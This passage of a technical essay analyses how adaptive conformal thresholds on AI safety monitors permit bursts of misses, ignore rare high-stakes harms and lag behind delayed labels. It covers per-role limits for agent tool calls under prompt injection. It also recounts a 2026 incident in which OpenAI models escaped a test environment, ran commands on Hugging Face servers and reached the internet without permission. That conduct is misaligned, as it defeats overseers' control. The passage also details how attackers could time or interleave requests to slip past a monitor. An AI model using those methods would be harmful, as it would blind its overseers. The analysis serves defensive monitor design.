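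Counting only harmful requests would stop harmless traffic from raising the threshold. Harmful requests that the monitor catches would raise it instead, and 1,000 of these in a row would take it from 0.5 to 1. Bursts would be as long as before, but counted in harmful requests. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a run of 22 misses would span about 2,200 requests.

Harmless requests can also prolong a burst. This matters for a monitor that uses one threshold for many users, because one user's harmful requests are usually mixed with other people's harmless ones. If m harmless requests arrive between each harmful request and the next, the threshold falls by only 0.0095 − 0.0005m per harmful request. With nine in between, a monitor whose threshold starts at its ceiling of 1 misses 40 harmful requests with a score of 0.8, instead of the 22 it misses with none in between. With nineteen in between, the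 threshold returns to 1 before each harmful request, so the monitor misses every one. It still meets its target, because one miss in twenty requests is exactly the most the target allows. Mixed traffic can produce this pattern by accident, and an attacker could produce it on purpose.

### When clustering changes the harm

If each miss does separate damage, the timing of the misses makes no difference. A monitor that lets through 25 insults to 25 people does the same harm whether it misses them within a minute or over a day. The total harm is the number of misses times the harm of each, so a limit on the average miss rate also limits the average harm. A burst can do less damage than the same number of scattered misses. For example, if one person obtains the same dangerous instructions 25 times, the last 24 copies add little harm to the first.

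The result is different when a harmful task consists of several steps and the monitor can stop it at any of them. Suppose a task has five harmful steps and succeeds only if the monitor misses all five. If the misses are independent and each has a probability of 5%, the task's probability of success is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But the guarantee does not include independence, so an operator cannot use this calculation to conclude that a 5% miss rate is ample protection. Even with no slack, the guarantee permits 25 misses in a row, which is enough for five such tasks one after another.

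It is also doubtful that misses are independent, because the steps of one task often come from the same agent, concern the same target and use similar commands. If the classifier misses one step, it may miss the next for the same reason. In the extreme case, it recognises either all the steps or none, and a task has a 5% chance of success. That is 160,000 times the chance with independent misses, although the average miss rate is the same.

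Real tasks can be much longer than five steps. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. If every step counted as harmful and scored 0.5, the monitor in the running example would miss all 32 after a quiet period, because it would miss up to 53 such steps in a row. If every step scored 0.8 and no other requests arrived between steps, it would escalate the twenty-third. If nine harmless requests separated each of those 0.8 steps from the next, it would again miss all 32.

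These calculations simplify what would happen in practice. Many steps of an attack, such as listing the files in a folder, look harmless even to a careful reviewer. These steps do not count as misses and do not lower the threshold, so an attacker needs fewer misses than there are steps. Escalating one step may reveal the whole attack if the reviewer looks at what the agent did before, but it may also achieve nothing if the agent can try another route.

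Control engineers analyze whether a machine remains stable without assuming that deadline misses are independent. Vreman and colleagues represent the sequences that a constraint permits as paths through a graph. Each met or missed deadline changes the machine's state in a known way, and they estimate how fast a disturbance can grow along the worst path. If that rate is below 1, disturbances die out under every permitted sequence.

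An operator can apply the same test to the five-step task by asking whether the guarantee permits five misses in a row. A bound of the form αk + C√k rules this out only if C is below about 2.12. The constant-step update rules it out only with a step size of at least 0.264, at which a single miss would lower the threshold by a quarter of its range. Even then, this would protect only against steps that arrive with no other traffic in between.

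### Controlling runs of misses directly

Two records with the same coverage can have very different runs of errors. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which a method gets 12 of 15 rounds right. In one record, the three errors form a run of two and a run of one, so the average run length is 1.5. In the other, they form a single run of three. An ideal model, whose errors are independent and occur at rate α, has an average run length of 1/(1 − α), or about 1.05 for α = 0.05. An average of exactly 1 would be suspicious, because it would mean that errors never occur in consecutive rounds, as independent errors sometimes do.

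The loss is a counter of consecutive errors that returns to zero after a correct round. For the ideal model, its average is α/(1 − α), which is 1/19 in the running example. A run of b misses adds 1 + 2 + … + b = b(b + 1)/2 to the total, so a long run adds far more than the same number of isolated misses. In a window of 500 requests, 25 separate misses give an average of 0.05, but 25 in a row give 0.65, more than twelve times the ideal value. Limiting the counter's average also limits the miss rate, because the counter is at least 1 whenever the monitor misses.

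With this counter in place of e_t and a target of 1/19, the threshold in the running example would fall by about 0.01 after the first miss, 0.02 after the second and 0.03 after the third. If the threshold started at its ceiling, the monitor would miss 6 consecutive requests instead of 22 at a score of 0.8, 10 instead of 53 at a score of 0.5, and 14 instead of 106 at a score of 0.

Feldman and colleagues prove their guarantee only for bounded losses, and the counter has no upper limit. They suggest capping it at a large number, but they did not do so in their experiments because it stayed low without a cap.

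The guarantee also applies only to the counter's average. Over a million requests, a target of 1/19 allows the counter's values to add up to about 52,600. If there were no other misses, a single run of 323 would use nearly all of that total and still meet the target. The figures above show that the update itself would end most runs much sooner, but a bound on the average does not guarantee it.

More seriously for a monitor, any request that is not a miss resets the counter, even a harmless one from someone else. If such a request arrives between each step of an attack and the next, the counter never rises above 1, and the threshold falls barely faster than under the ordinary update. Keeping a separate counter for each user or agent session would avoid this, as long as the attacker stays in one session and someone labels the misses.

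## Misses concentrated on rare, high-stakes inputs

A limit on the miss rate doesn't restrict when misses occur or which requests they fall on. A monitor can meet its target in every window and still miss the requests that matter most, as long as those requests are rare enough. With α = 0.05, they can make up as many as one in twenty scored rounds, and all harmful requests together are probably rarer than that on most public services.

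### The base rate

If a share π of all requests is harmful and the monitor misses a share v of those, the miss rate over all requests is πv. A limit of α on this rate allows v to be as high as α/π, and when π is at most α, the monitor may miss every harmful request. The same holds within windows. If no 500 consecutive requests contain more than 25 harmful ones, a monitor that never escalates meets the target in every such window without using any slack.

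The adaptive update can by itself concentrate misses on rare harmful requests, because after a miss, nineteen harmless requests are enough to return the threshold to its ceiling. If every thousandth request is harmful, the monitor misses every harmful request that scores below 1, however long it runs, and its coverage is still 99.9%.

A smaller α helps only in the long run. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, α = 0.00005 would eventually limit the misses to 5% of harmful requests. But the slack is still about 101 misses, enough for the monitor to miss every harmful request in a stretch of more than 100,000 requests. The right α also depends on how common harmful requests are, which changes over time. If they became ten times rarer, the same α would allow the monitor to miss half of them.

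### Counting only harmful requests

The operator can avoid this problem by counting only harmful requests as scored rounds. α then limits v directly, whatever the value of π. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves the equivalent result for fixed thresholds. If the examples are exchangeable and the method ranks each new example only against past examples with the same label, the chance of an error is at most α for each label.

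*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates monitors for the actions of AI agents and reports both rates, one counting everything and one counting only attacks. Attacks made up 85% to 94% of the relevant data in its tests, so the two rates were close (5.0% and 5.5% for one monitor on GPT-4o). The choice of which rounds to score matters a great deal on real traffic with few attacks, but it has little visible effect on benchmarks with this many.

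Counting only harmful requests makes the window much longer, as the table shows for a window of 500 scored rounds. The middle column assumes no slack.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests the monitor may miss if every request counts | Requests needed for a window of 500 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 500,000 |

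A service with 10,000 requests a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, would take 50 days to fill a window of 500 harmful requests. The slack is also counted in harmful requests, so the bound allows 125 of the 500 to get through. The bound also allows 106 misses in a row, or every harmful request for more than ten days. The threshold moves only when someone labels a harmful request, including any the monitor let through.

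When harm is this rare, a miss rate over a short stretch isn't useful, whichever rounds are scored. Any 500 consecutive requests contain an average of 0.5 harmful requests, and if there is exactly one, the monitor misses either 0% or 100% of the harm.

### A small group among the harmful requests

The same problem can occur when the monitor counts only harmful requests. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, 20 ask for help with a weapon and 980 ask for insults. Without slack, the 5% target allows 50 misses. The monitor could miss all 20 weapon requests and 30 of the insult requests, for a miss rate of 5% overall and 3.1% on the insult requests.

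If a group makes up a share ρ of the scored rounds, the limit allows a miss rate of α/ρ within the group, or 100% if ρ is at most α. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the borderline case, in which a method never covers a minority group with frequency α. Slack makes this worse, because the adaptive update allows 150 misses in 1,000 rounds and so could miss all of a group with a share of up to 15%.

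A classifier that gives the group low scores is enough to cause this, even without an attacker. Suppose the 980 requests for insults have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and every weapon request scores 0.3, perhaps because the classifier saw few of them in training. The adaptive update then settles at a threshold of about 0.42, where the monitor misses all the weapon requests and 3.1% of the insults. The overall miss rate is exactly on target, so the threshold doesn't tend to fall further.

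The damage depends on how much more the rare misses cost. Let C be the harm from missing a high-stakes request and c the harm from missing an ordinary one. If a window contains h high-stakes requests and the limit allows M misses, with h no larger than M, the worst total is

hC + (M − h)c.

With C = 100 and c = 1, the example above gives a total of 20 × 100 + 30 = 2,030. If the monitor missed 5% of each group, the total would be 149. The ratio of the two totals can't exceed 1/α, which is 20 here, but approaches it as C grows.

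### Weighting misses by cost

With online risk control, the operator could assign a loss of 1 to a missed weapon request and 0.01 to a missed insult. The operator must then also lower the limit on average loss. A limit of 0.05 would allow a total loss of 50 over 1,000 rounds, but missing all 1,000 requests would add up to only 29.8. A limit equal to 5% of that worst case is 0.00149 per round, or 1.49 over 1,000 rounds, which is enough for one missed weapon request but not two.

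That calculation leaves out the slack. With η = 0.01, the update's bound on the total loss over k rounds is 0.00149k + 101, and the 101 could consist entirely of missed weapon requests, so all 20 in the example could still get through. But over a million rounds, the bound allows at most 1,591 of 20,000 weapon requests to be missed, or 8%, so cost weighting protects them in the long run.

It protects them only at the share the operator assumed. If weapon requests fell from 2% to 0.2% of harmful requests, the same limit would allow the monitor to miss three quarters of them. The monitor also still uses one threshold for all requests, so to catch weapon requests that score 0.3, it has to escalate every other request that scores 0.3 or more.

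A related approach controls the tail of the loss instead of its average. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of rounds. In the example, that is 50 of the 1,000 rounds. If the monitor misses all 20 weapon requests and 30 insults, the CVaR is 20.3/50, or 0.41. If it misses one weapon request and 49 insults, the CVaR is 0.03, although the plain miss rate is 5% in both cases.

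*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) applies this idea online, with a threshold that adapts to shifts in the data. In one experiment, a filter removed language model answers that a classifier rated too toxic. The loss was the highest toxicity rating that humans gave any remaining answer, or zero if none remained. The experimenters made highly toxic answers more common over time. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR with a fixed threshold, which requires exchangeable data.

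Tail control is useful when reviewers can say how bad a miss was but nobody can sort requests into groups beforehand. It can still miss very rare harms. A limit of 0.1 on the CVaR above allows a total loss of 5 in the worst 50 rounds, so if 1,000 requests included five about weapons, all five could get through.

### Separate limits for named groups

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold and update it only on that group's rounds. Every earlier bound then applies within the group. If weapon-related requests form a group, the monitor misses at most 0.05n + 100.95 of any n consecutive scored rounds in that group.

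Each group therefore has its own slack. If a group's threshold starts at the ceiling, the bound gives no protection for the group's first 106 rounds. When every request is a scored round and the group makes up 2% of traffic, it reaches 106 rounds after about 5,300 requests. If only harmful requests are scored and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a group with 2% of the harmful requests reaches 106 rounds after about 5.3 million requests. Twenty groups have a combined slack of about 2,019 misses.

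A lower starting threshold removes the problem at the beginning. The bound for the first n rounds is αn + λ_1/η + 1 − α, where λ_1 is the starting value. If λ_1 is 0, the monitor starts by escalating the whole group and can miss at most five of the first 100 scored rounds. This protection lasts only until a long quiet period raises the threshold to its ceiling.

The monitor also has to recognise the group before it applies the threshold. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves its guarantees only for groups that do not depend on the prediction made in that round, so "requests that the monitor let through" is not a permitted group. "Requests that mention explosives" is permitted, but most of these requests may be harmless, in which case the base-rate problem returns inside the group unless only the harmful ones count.

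Another option is to use a separate classifier for each kind of harm. Vovk's result for labels then gives each kind its own threshold, and the monitor escalates a request if any classifier reaches its threshold. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on both the input and the label, and its tests include detecting toxic comments. Its error shrinks as one over the square root of the average number of examples per group. Both results concern calibration on a fixed set of examples, so they do not limit misses in a window of changing traffic.

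### Groups that overlap

A request about a weapon may also be in French and come from a new user. If each of these three groups has its own threshold, the thresholds may differ. Using the lowest one is safe but produces more false alarms than necessary. MultiValid Prediction (MVP), a method from Bastani and colleagues, looks for one threshold that suits all the groups a request belongs to.

MVP divides the range of possible thresholds into buckets. For every group and bucket, it records how much coverage has been above or below the target. When a request arrives, MVP combines these records over the request's groups into one number per bucket. It then finds two neighbouring buckets, one with too many misses and one with too few, and picks randomly between them, with probabilities that balance the two. If every bucket has had too many misses, it uses the most cautious threshold.

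Bastani and colleagues tested this on 20 years of stock returns with 20 overlapping groups of trading days (every day, every second day, every third day and so on). They added more noise to days that belonged to more groups. Adaptive conformal inference met the coverage target overall but fell below it in most groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. It made up the difference by exceeding the target on days that belonged only to the group of all days. MVP was close to the target in every group.

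The theorem is much weaker than this result. Its bound on the error is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds in which a group used a particular bucket. That rate is nearly the best possible, but the constant factor is large. With two groups and 20 buckets, the bound exceeds 100% until a group has used one bucket at least 70,000 times, even with the most favourable value of a constant that the theorem leaves open. Bastani and colleagues think the bound depends this strongly on the number of groups and buckets only because of their proof method.

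Bharti and colleagues obtain a better bound for small groups. Their threshold is a sum with one term for each group the request belongs to, and a betting scheme adjusts each term without a step size. For a million harmful requests, 2% of them weapon requests, and two groups (weapon requests and all harmful requests), their theorem allows at most 1,226 misses among the 20,000 weapon requests, or 6.1%. In the first 1,000 rounds, it allows misses on 17 of the 20 weapon requests. The bound applies only to windows that start at round 1. For a later window, one can only subtract two such bounds, which near round one million allows about 450 missed weapon requests above the target.

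### Separate limits for each role in a tool call

For AI agents, the groups are easy to name. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send an email", and each argument of a call has a role. Rahman and colleagues distinguish targets (such as a recipient or a payment account), credentials, commands, content and a few other roles. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. It's often acceptable for this untrusted text to influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine which account receives a payment. A miss here is an argument that the monitor allows even though untrusted text has changed it against the user's intent.

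Targets made up about 12% of all arguments in the paper's data, so an overall limit of 1% allows a miss rate as high as about 8% for targets. The paper also proves that better use of the overall loss can't solve this. Suppose two sets of data have the same scores and the same number of misses, but all the misses fall on content in one and on targets in the other. A monitor calibrated only on the overall loss gets identical information from both, so it sets the same threshold. To keep the miss rate for targets below α in the second case, it must keep the overall rate below αρ in both, where ρ is the share of targets.

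Their own method sets a threshold for each role from labelled examples. It uses the most permissive threshold at which

(misses among the examples + 1)/(n + 1)

is no more than the role's limit, where n is the number of examples with that role. Even with no misses, this fraction is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 examples. There were 145 to 531 examples of targets for each model but only 0 to 22 of credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers the pool's average, and credentials within it could do much worse, although no changed credential got through in the tests. A 1% limit for credentials alone, with 95% confidence, would need about 300 examples, and combining all six models gave only 91.

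The experiments used recorded runs of six language models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks containing hidden text meant to hijack an agent. The table compares one overall limit with separate limits for each role, mostly on AgentDojo.

| Result | One overall limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for targets, GPT-4o | 10.5% | 0% |
| Tests with new attacks or models that stayed within a 2% limit for targets | 57.5% | 100% |
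| Tests with unfamiliar tools that stayed within the same limit | 12 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Harmless arguments blocked or changed | 16.4% | 30.6% |
| Tasks completed if the monitor rejects flagged calls | 27.4% | 9.9% |

On InjecAgent, the overall limit was 10% and the overall miss rate only 2.9%, yet every attacked target got through.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to fix the single threshold by changing its loss. They weighted arguments by risk or by the rarity of their role, or counted only the riskiest argument in a call. With the miss rate for targets limited to 1%, every version exceeded the limit on at least one model, and the highest rate was 21.2%. Separate limits for each role kept the rate at or below 0.3%. Separating the roles mattered more than the conformal calculation, because simple fixed thresholds for each role also passed every test with new attacks or models.

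Separate limits cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 35.1% without any defence to 9.9%, or to 25.2% if the monitor restored suspicious arguments to trusted values instead of rejecting the call. When attackers avoided leaving the exact malicious value in the text, the original detector became almost useless. Recalibrated thresholds kept misses at or below 0.06%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless arguments. Wrong role labels also raised the miss rate for targets, to 1.9% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 4.5% when 30% were.

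These limits apply to argument values, not to the choice of tool or the order of calls. They also rely on exchangeability, so they do not bound the misses in a window. An operator could instead run the adaptive update separately for each role, but credentials are so rare that all the examples from any one model would fall within the first 106 rounds.

### Borrowing from similar inputs

If nobody can specify the groups, a monitor could base each threshold on similar past requests. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) does this for forecasts. The method gives each recent score a weight that falls exponentially with the distance between that score's input and the new one, then takes the threshold from the weighted scores. The adaptive update adjusts a single nominal error level shared by all inputs.

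In one simulation, the noise in a series depended on the series' previous value. Methods with one threshold for all inputs had the right coverage on average, but their intervals were almost equally wide everywhere, so they covered too little where the noise was high. The localised method widened its intervals there, but its intervals were still narrower on average (3.57 against 3.74 for adaptive conformal inference). On real data, its advantage was mainly narrower intervals. For five exchange-traded funds in volatile periods, both methods covered 89.0% of days, and the localised intervals were 8% narrower.

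The guarantee still applies only to the long-run average over all inputs. At its most cautious setting, the method uses the most extreme score in its recent list as the threshold. A monitor built this way would miss a harmful request that scored lower than everything in the list, and the update couldn't lower the threshold any further. Lai and Raskutti's bound also requires that such cases contribute little, which an operator can check during the run. They leave stronger guarantees for local coverage to future work.

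Rare inputs also have few neighbours. The simulations used the last 200 observations, so a group that makes up 2% of inputs would supply about four of them. The threshold for that group would depend either on very few examples or on requests that are not very similar to the group's own.

### Why no method can protect every input

The ideal guarantee would limit the chance of a miss to 5% for each possible request. Vovk proves that no useful method can do this without further assumptions, even when the data are independent draws from one source. His proof adapts an earlier one by Lei and Wasserman.

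If a harmless request has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any round, the chance that it appeared among the million past requests a monitor has learned from is at most 0.1%. If the request were harmful and everything else were the same, the monitor's data would therefore be unchanged at least 99.9% of the time. So a monitor that escalates the request 95% of the time when it is harmful must escalate it at least 94.9% of the time when it is harmless. The same argument applies to every request this rare, so the monitor has to escalate nearly 95% of all new requests. Requests that recur often, such as a jailbreak that many people copy word for word, are an exception because the monitor can learn about each one separately.

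Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that limits the miss rate to α in every group with a share of at least δ, including groups nobody has thought of. A simple way to achieve this is to reduce the overall miss rate to αδ. Even if all the misses fell on one group with share δ, its miss rate would be only α. With α at 5%, protecting every group that makes up at least 2% of harmful requests would require an overall miss rate of 0.1%. Setting a fixed threshold would then require at least 999 labelled harmful requests, and with exactly 999, the threshold would be their lowest score.

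Their main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, any method's prediction intervals must be about as wide, on average, as those of the simple solution. For a monitor, a very wide interval corresponds to a very low threshold.

Stronger guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold from the past examples in each sufficiently common group that contains the new input, then use the most cautious of these thresholds. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the thresholds are close to the best of this kind only if the collection is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. With n examples, the VC dimension should be well below δn/(log n)². Twenty groups have a VC dimension of at most four. A collection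 whose VC dimension exceeds about 2n can be as hard to protect as all groups at once.

An operator could also specify a weighting instead of a group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as a partial way around Vovk's result. The operator chooses a function of the input beforehand, and coverage must be right when each input is weighted by that function. A group is the special case where the function is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. For a monitor, the function could be an estimate of how much harm a request might do, which would make coverage right on average per unit of estimated harm.

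Both approaches require someone to anticipate the harm. A new kind of attack has no group or weight of its own until an operator adds one. Until then, the monitor can miss every instance of the attack, as long as those instances make up less than 5% of the scored rounds.

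## Calibration lag and inputs timed to exploit it

When attackers switch to a new kind of request, the alarm threshold takes time to adjust. The calibration lag is the number of rounds this adjustment takes. The lag arises partly because each label moves the threshold only a small step, and partly because labels arrive some time after the requests they describe. The burst lengths calculated earlier include only the effect of small steps, because they were calculated as if the operator knew whether each request was a miss before the next one arrived.

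### What a label delay adds

Suppose that every label arrives d rounds late. The update then has to use the outcome of an older round:

λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t + η(α − e_{t−d})).

With d = 0, this is the update used so far. Now let an attack begin after a quiet period, when the threshold is at its ceiling of 1. For the next d rounds, the only labels that arrive describe harmless requests from before the attack. The threshold stays at 1, and every harmful request that scores below 1 gets through. After that, labels for the missed requests arrive one by one, and the threshold falls by 0.0095 each time. The delay therefore adds d misses to the burst. (A threshold that starts below the ceiling keeps rising during the delay, which adds up to one further miss for every 19 rounds of delay.)

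The delay also causes trouble after the burst, because the threshold keeps falling once it is low enough to catch the attack. At that point the labels for the last d misses have not yet arrived, and each one lowers the threshold by another 0.0095 when it does. The table shows this for harmful requests that score 0.8.

| Delay in rounds | Misses in a row | Lowest threshold | Rounds needed to climb back to 0 |
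|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0.791 | none |
| 50 | 72 | 0.316 | none |
| 100 | 122 | −0.159 | 318 |
| 500 | 522 | −3.959 | 7,918 |

The monitor escalates every request while the threshold is at or below 0. Stopping the threshold from falling below 0, as an operator might therefore want to do, would break the guarantee, because negative values record misses that later rounds still have to offset. With a floor at 0 and a label delay of 500 rounds, this cycle could repeat forever. The threshold rises from 0 to 0.5 over 1,000 harmless requests. The monitor then lets through 537 harmful requests with a score of 0.4 before the threshold drops below 0.4. The remaining labels arrive over the next 500 rounds, returning the threshold to 0. The miss rate over the cycle is 26%.

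### The window bound with delayed labels

The same delay occurs in forecasting, because nobody can check a forecast for next week until next week. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, bound its effect for forecasts h steps ahead. With a constant step, the number of errors in n forecasts differs from αn by at most

(b + |q|)/η + h,

where the scores lie between −b and b and q is the starting threshold. The ordinary case is h = 1, so a delay of d corresponds to h = d + 1, and each extra round of delay adds one possible error. As n grows, h/n shrinks to zero, so the delay has no effect on the long-run rate.

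For the monitor, the earlier derivation needs only one change. A miss can still happen only while the threshold is above 0, but at that moment up to d + 1 outcomes have not yet entered the update. If all of them are misses, they can take the threshold down to −(d + 1)η(1 − α). Any k consecutive requests therefore contain at most

αk + 1/η + (d + 1)(1 − α)

misses. With a delay of 50, the limit for 500 requests in the running example rises from 125 to 173, and the longest possible run rises from 106 to 156. If the delay is 394 rounds or more, the bound allows the monitor to miss all 500.

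Wang and Hyndman's own window bound is looser. They add the cumulative bounds at the window's start and end, which counts the slack twice. With the same delay and a threshold that starts at its ceiling, this gives 327 misses instead of 173. They note that such bounds may be uninformative for windows of fixed length.

Review time is measured in hours but d is measured in rounds, so d doubles if traffic doubles. At 10,000 requests a day, 394 requests arrive in about 57 minutes, so a review time of one hour already removes the protection for a window of 500. Counting only harmful requests makes d much smaller on an ordinary day, since few of them arrive within an hour. But d then grows with the attack, because it equals the number of harmful requests that arrive before the first label. An operator who cannot state a maximum for d cannot promise any finite slack.

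### How long a label can take

An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how long a label can take to arrive when an agent's actions affect someone else's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. They were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

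Nine days passed between the first commands and the discovery of whose agents had sent them. For part of that time, Hugging Face knew that the actions were harmful, but OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

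If a monitor checked 10,000 actions a day and every label took nine days, d would be 90,000 and the slack would be about 85,600 misses. If only harmful actions counted and one in 1,000 was harmful, d would be 90 and the slack would be about 186 misses. The incident is evidence only about the length of the delay, since it did not test an adaptive threshold.

### What an adversary changes

Like the long-run bound, the window bound holds even against an attacker who knows the threshold and chooses each request in response. If labels arrive immediately, this attacker can get at most 125 misses in any 500 requests, but can choose when they occur, for example during the steps of a single task.

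The threshold's recovery time limits how often these bursts can happen. After a run of 106 misses, the threshold takes about 2,014 rounds without a miss to return to its ceiling. The longest burst could therefore recur every 2,120 requests, or nearly five times a day on a service that handles 10,000 requests a day. With a label delay of one hour, a burst could contain 523 misses, but the threshold would then take most of a day to recover. The average miss rate is 5% in both cases.

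As explained earlier, quiet traffic keeps the threshold at or near its ceiling, so an attack that starts on an ordinary day already has the most favourable conditions, even without perfect timing. To time requests perfectly, an attacker would need to know the current threshold, the score of each planned request and the label delay. The update is deterministic, so the threshold can be calculated from its starting value, the step size and all past outcomes, but these include the outcomes of other users' requests, which an outsider normally cannot see.

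Starting from the ceiling, the monitor misses 6 requests in a row if they score 0.95, and 106 if they score 0. An attacker who can make harmful requests look harmless to the classifier therefore gains more than one who can only choose when to send them.

An attacker might also want to cause false alarms. After a burst, especially with delayed labels, the monitor escalates a large share of legitimate traffic, and reviewers may not keep up. The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms.

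### Experiments with adversarial inputs

Researchers have tested conformal methods on inputs altered to mislead the classifier, mostly images with tiny pixel changes. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked image classifiers with only standard training. Three conformal methods kept good coverage, but their prediction sets contained almost all the possible classes. On normal images, the sets averaged 1.03 classes out of 10 on one dataset and 2.39 out of 100 on another. The equivalent is a monitor with a threshold so low that it escalates nearly everything.

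Training the classifier on attacked images made the prediction sets much smaller, averaging 2.54 classes on the 10-class dataset and 14.29 on the 100-class one. On all four datasets, a refinement of this training called MART made the classifier's first guess right more often under attack than the basic form did, but it also made the prediction sets larger. An operator who wants few false alarms at a fixed miss rate should therefore measure false alarms directly instead of choosing the most accurate classifier.

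In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) also attacked the examples used to set the threshold. If these attacks are as strong as the later ones, the two sets of examples are exchangeable again and the usual guarantee returns. Stronger attacks during calibration make the threshold more cautious. For a target of 90%, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of later attack strengths. Their theory predicts that stronger calibration attacks shift this range of strengths without widening it, but in their experiments it also widened. The approach works only if the operator can anticipate roughly how strong the later attacks will be.

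Both studies use a fixed threshold, so the attacker can alter an image but cannot wait for the threshold to rise. Neither study tests inputs timed to exploit calibration lag, though other researchers may have. The experiments on adaptive thresholds described so far mostly use series such as prices and electricity demand, which do not react to the method.

### Larger steps

A larger step shortens the part of the lag that comes from small moves. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) compares step sizes on Amazon's share price with a coverage target of 90%. It tests the original adaptive conformal inference with steps of 0.005 and 0.1, and quantile tracking, a version that moves the threshold directly, with steps of 10% and 50% of the largest recent score. The table gives the longest run of errors for four forecasting models.

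| Forecasting model | Original method, small step | Original method, large step | Quantile tracking, small step | Quantile tracking, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Prophet | 13 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Theta | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformer | 21 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

With the larger step, the original method gave infinitely wide intervals on at least half of the days for two of the models. Quantile tracking avoided this, but its average interval width grew from 17.6 to 28.4 with the autoregressive model. With the Transformer it shrank from 70.4 to 54.2, so larger steps do not always widen the intervals. They would be drastic for a monitor, however. If scores go up to 1, a step of 50% lowers the threshold by 0.475 after a single miss.

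A larger step size η doesn't reduce label delay, and it makes the overshoot worse. With a delay of 50 rounds and requests that score 0.8, raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens the burst from 72 misses to 53, but the threshold then falls to about −4, and the monitor escalates everything for more than 800 rounds.

A long delay can keep the threshold from settling even when traffic is stable. Suppose that only harmful requests update the threshold and that their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Near the right value, the threshold's error x_t then follows, on average, x_{t+1} = x_t − ηx_{t−d}, where η is the step size and d is the delay. For η = 0.01, the error dies out only if the delay is at most 156 harmful requests. For η = 0.1, the limit is 15. With a longer delay, the threshold swings further each time because each correction responds to an outdated error.

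### Reacting to accumulated errors

PID control is a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity, such as the temperature of a furnace, near a target. It combines three corrections, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the expected change. In the conformal version, quantile tracking corrects for the current error. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani correct for accumulated error by adding an integrator, a term that depends on the running total of e_t − α. The integrator reacts weakly while the total is small and very strongly when it becomes large.

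Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the integrator on Google's share price, using a deliberately small step. With the Transformer model, quantile tracking alone covered the price on 81.7% of days and made up to 106 errors in a row. Adding the integrator raised coverage to 89.7%, cut the longest run of errors to 10 and reduced the average interval width from 281 to 108. With the autoregressive model, the longest run fell from 6 to 3, but the intervals became wider. Coverage fluctuated more near the end of the series. They attribute this partly to the running total, which covers the whole history and can be acceptable even when recent coverage is poor. They suggest totalling only the errors in a recent window.

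A monitor needs a further change. Its running total, S, should never fall below 0, because quiet traffic would otherwise store up misses, as it does without a ceiling on the threshold. The capped update is already an integrator of this kind, with a threshold of 1 − ηS. A curved rule can do better in a burst. Suppose that the threshold is

1 − (S/20)².

One isolated miss then lowers it from the ceiling by only 0.0023, compared with 0.0095 in the running example. But once S reaches 20, the monitor escalates everything, so S can never exceed 20.95. Every window of 500 requests therefore contains at most 45 misses, down from 125. Starting from the ceiling, the monitor misses 10 requests in a row when they score 0.8, down from 22, and at most 22 in a row at any score, down from 106.

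The drawback appears when the right threshold is well below the ceiling. At a threshold of 0.42, for example, S is about 15, and each miss lowers the threshold by about 0.07. The monitor then reacts as strongly as one with a step size between 0.07 and 0.08. Each round of label delay adds 0.95 misses to the bound, as before.

The integrator in the experiments doesn't give such a firm limit. Its permitted excess grows in proportion to t/log t, so it is about 67 times larger at round one million than at round 10,000. That is enough for long-run coverage but gives little protection to late windows.

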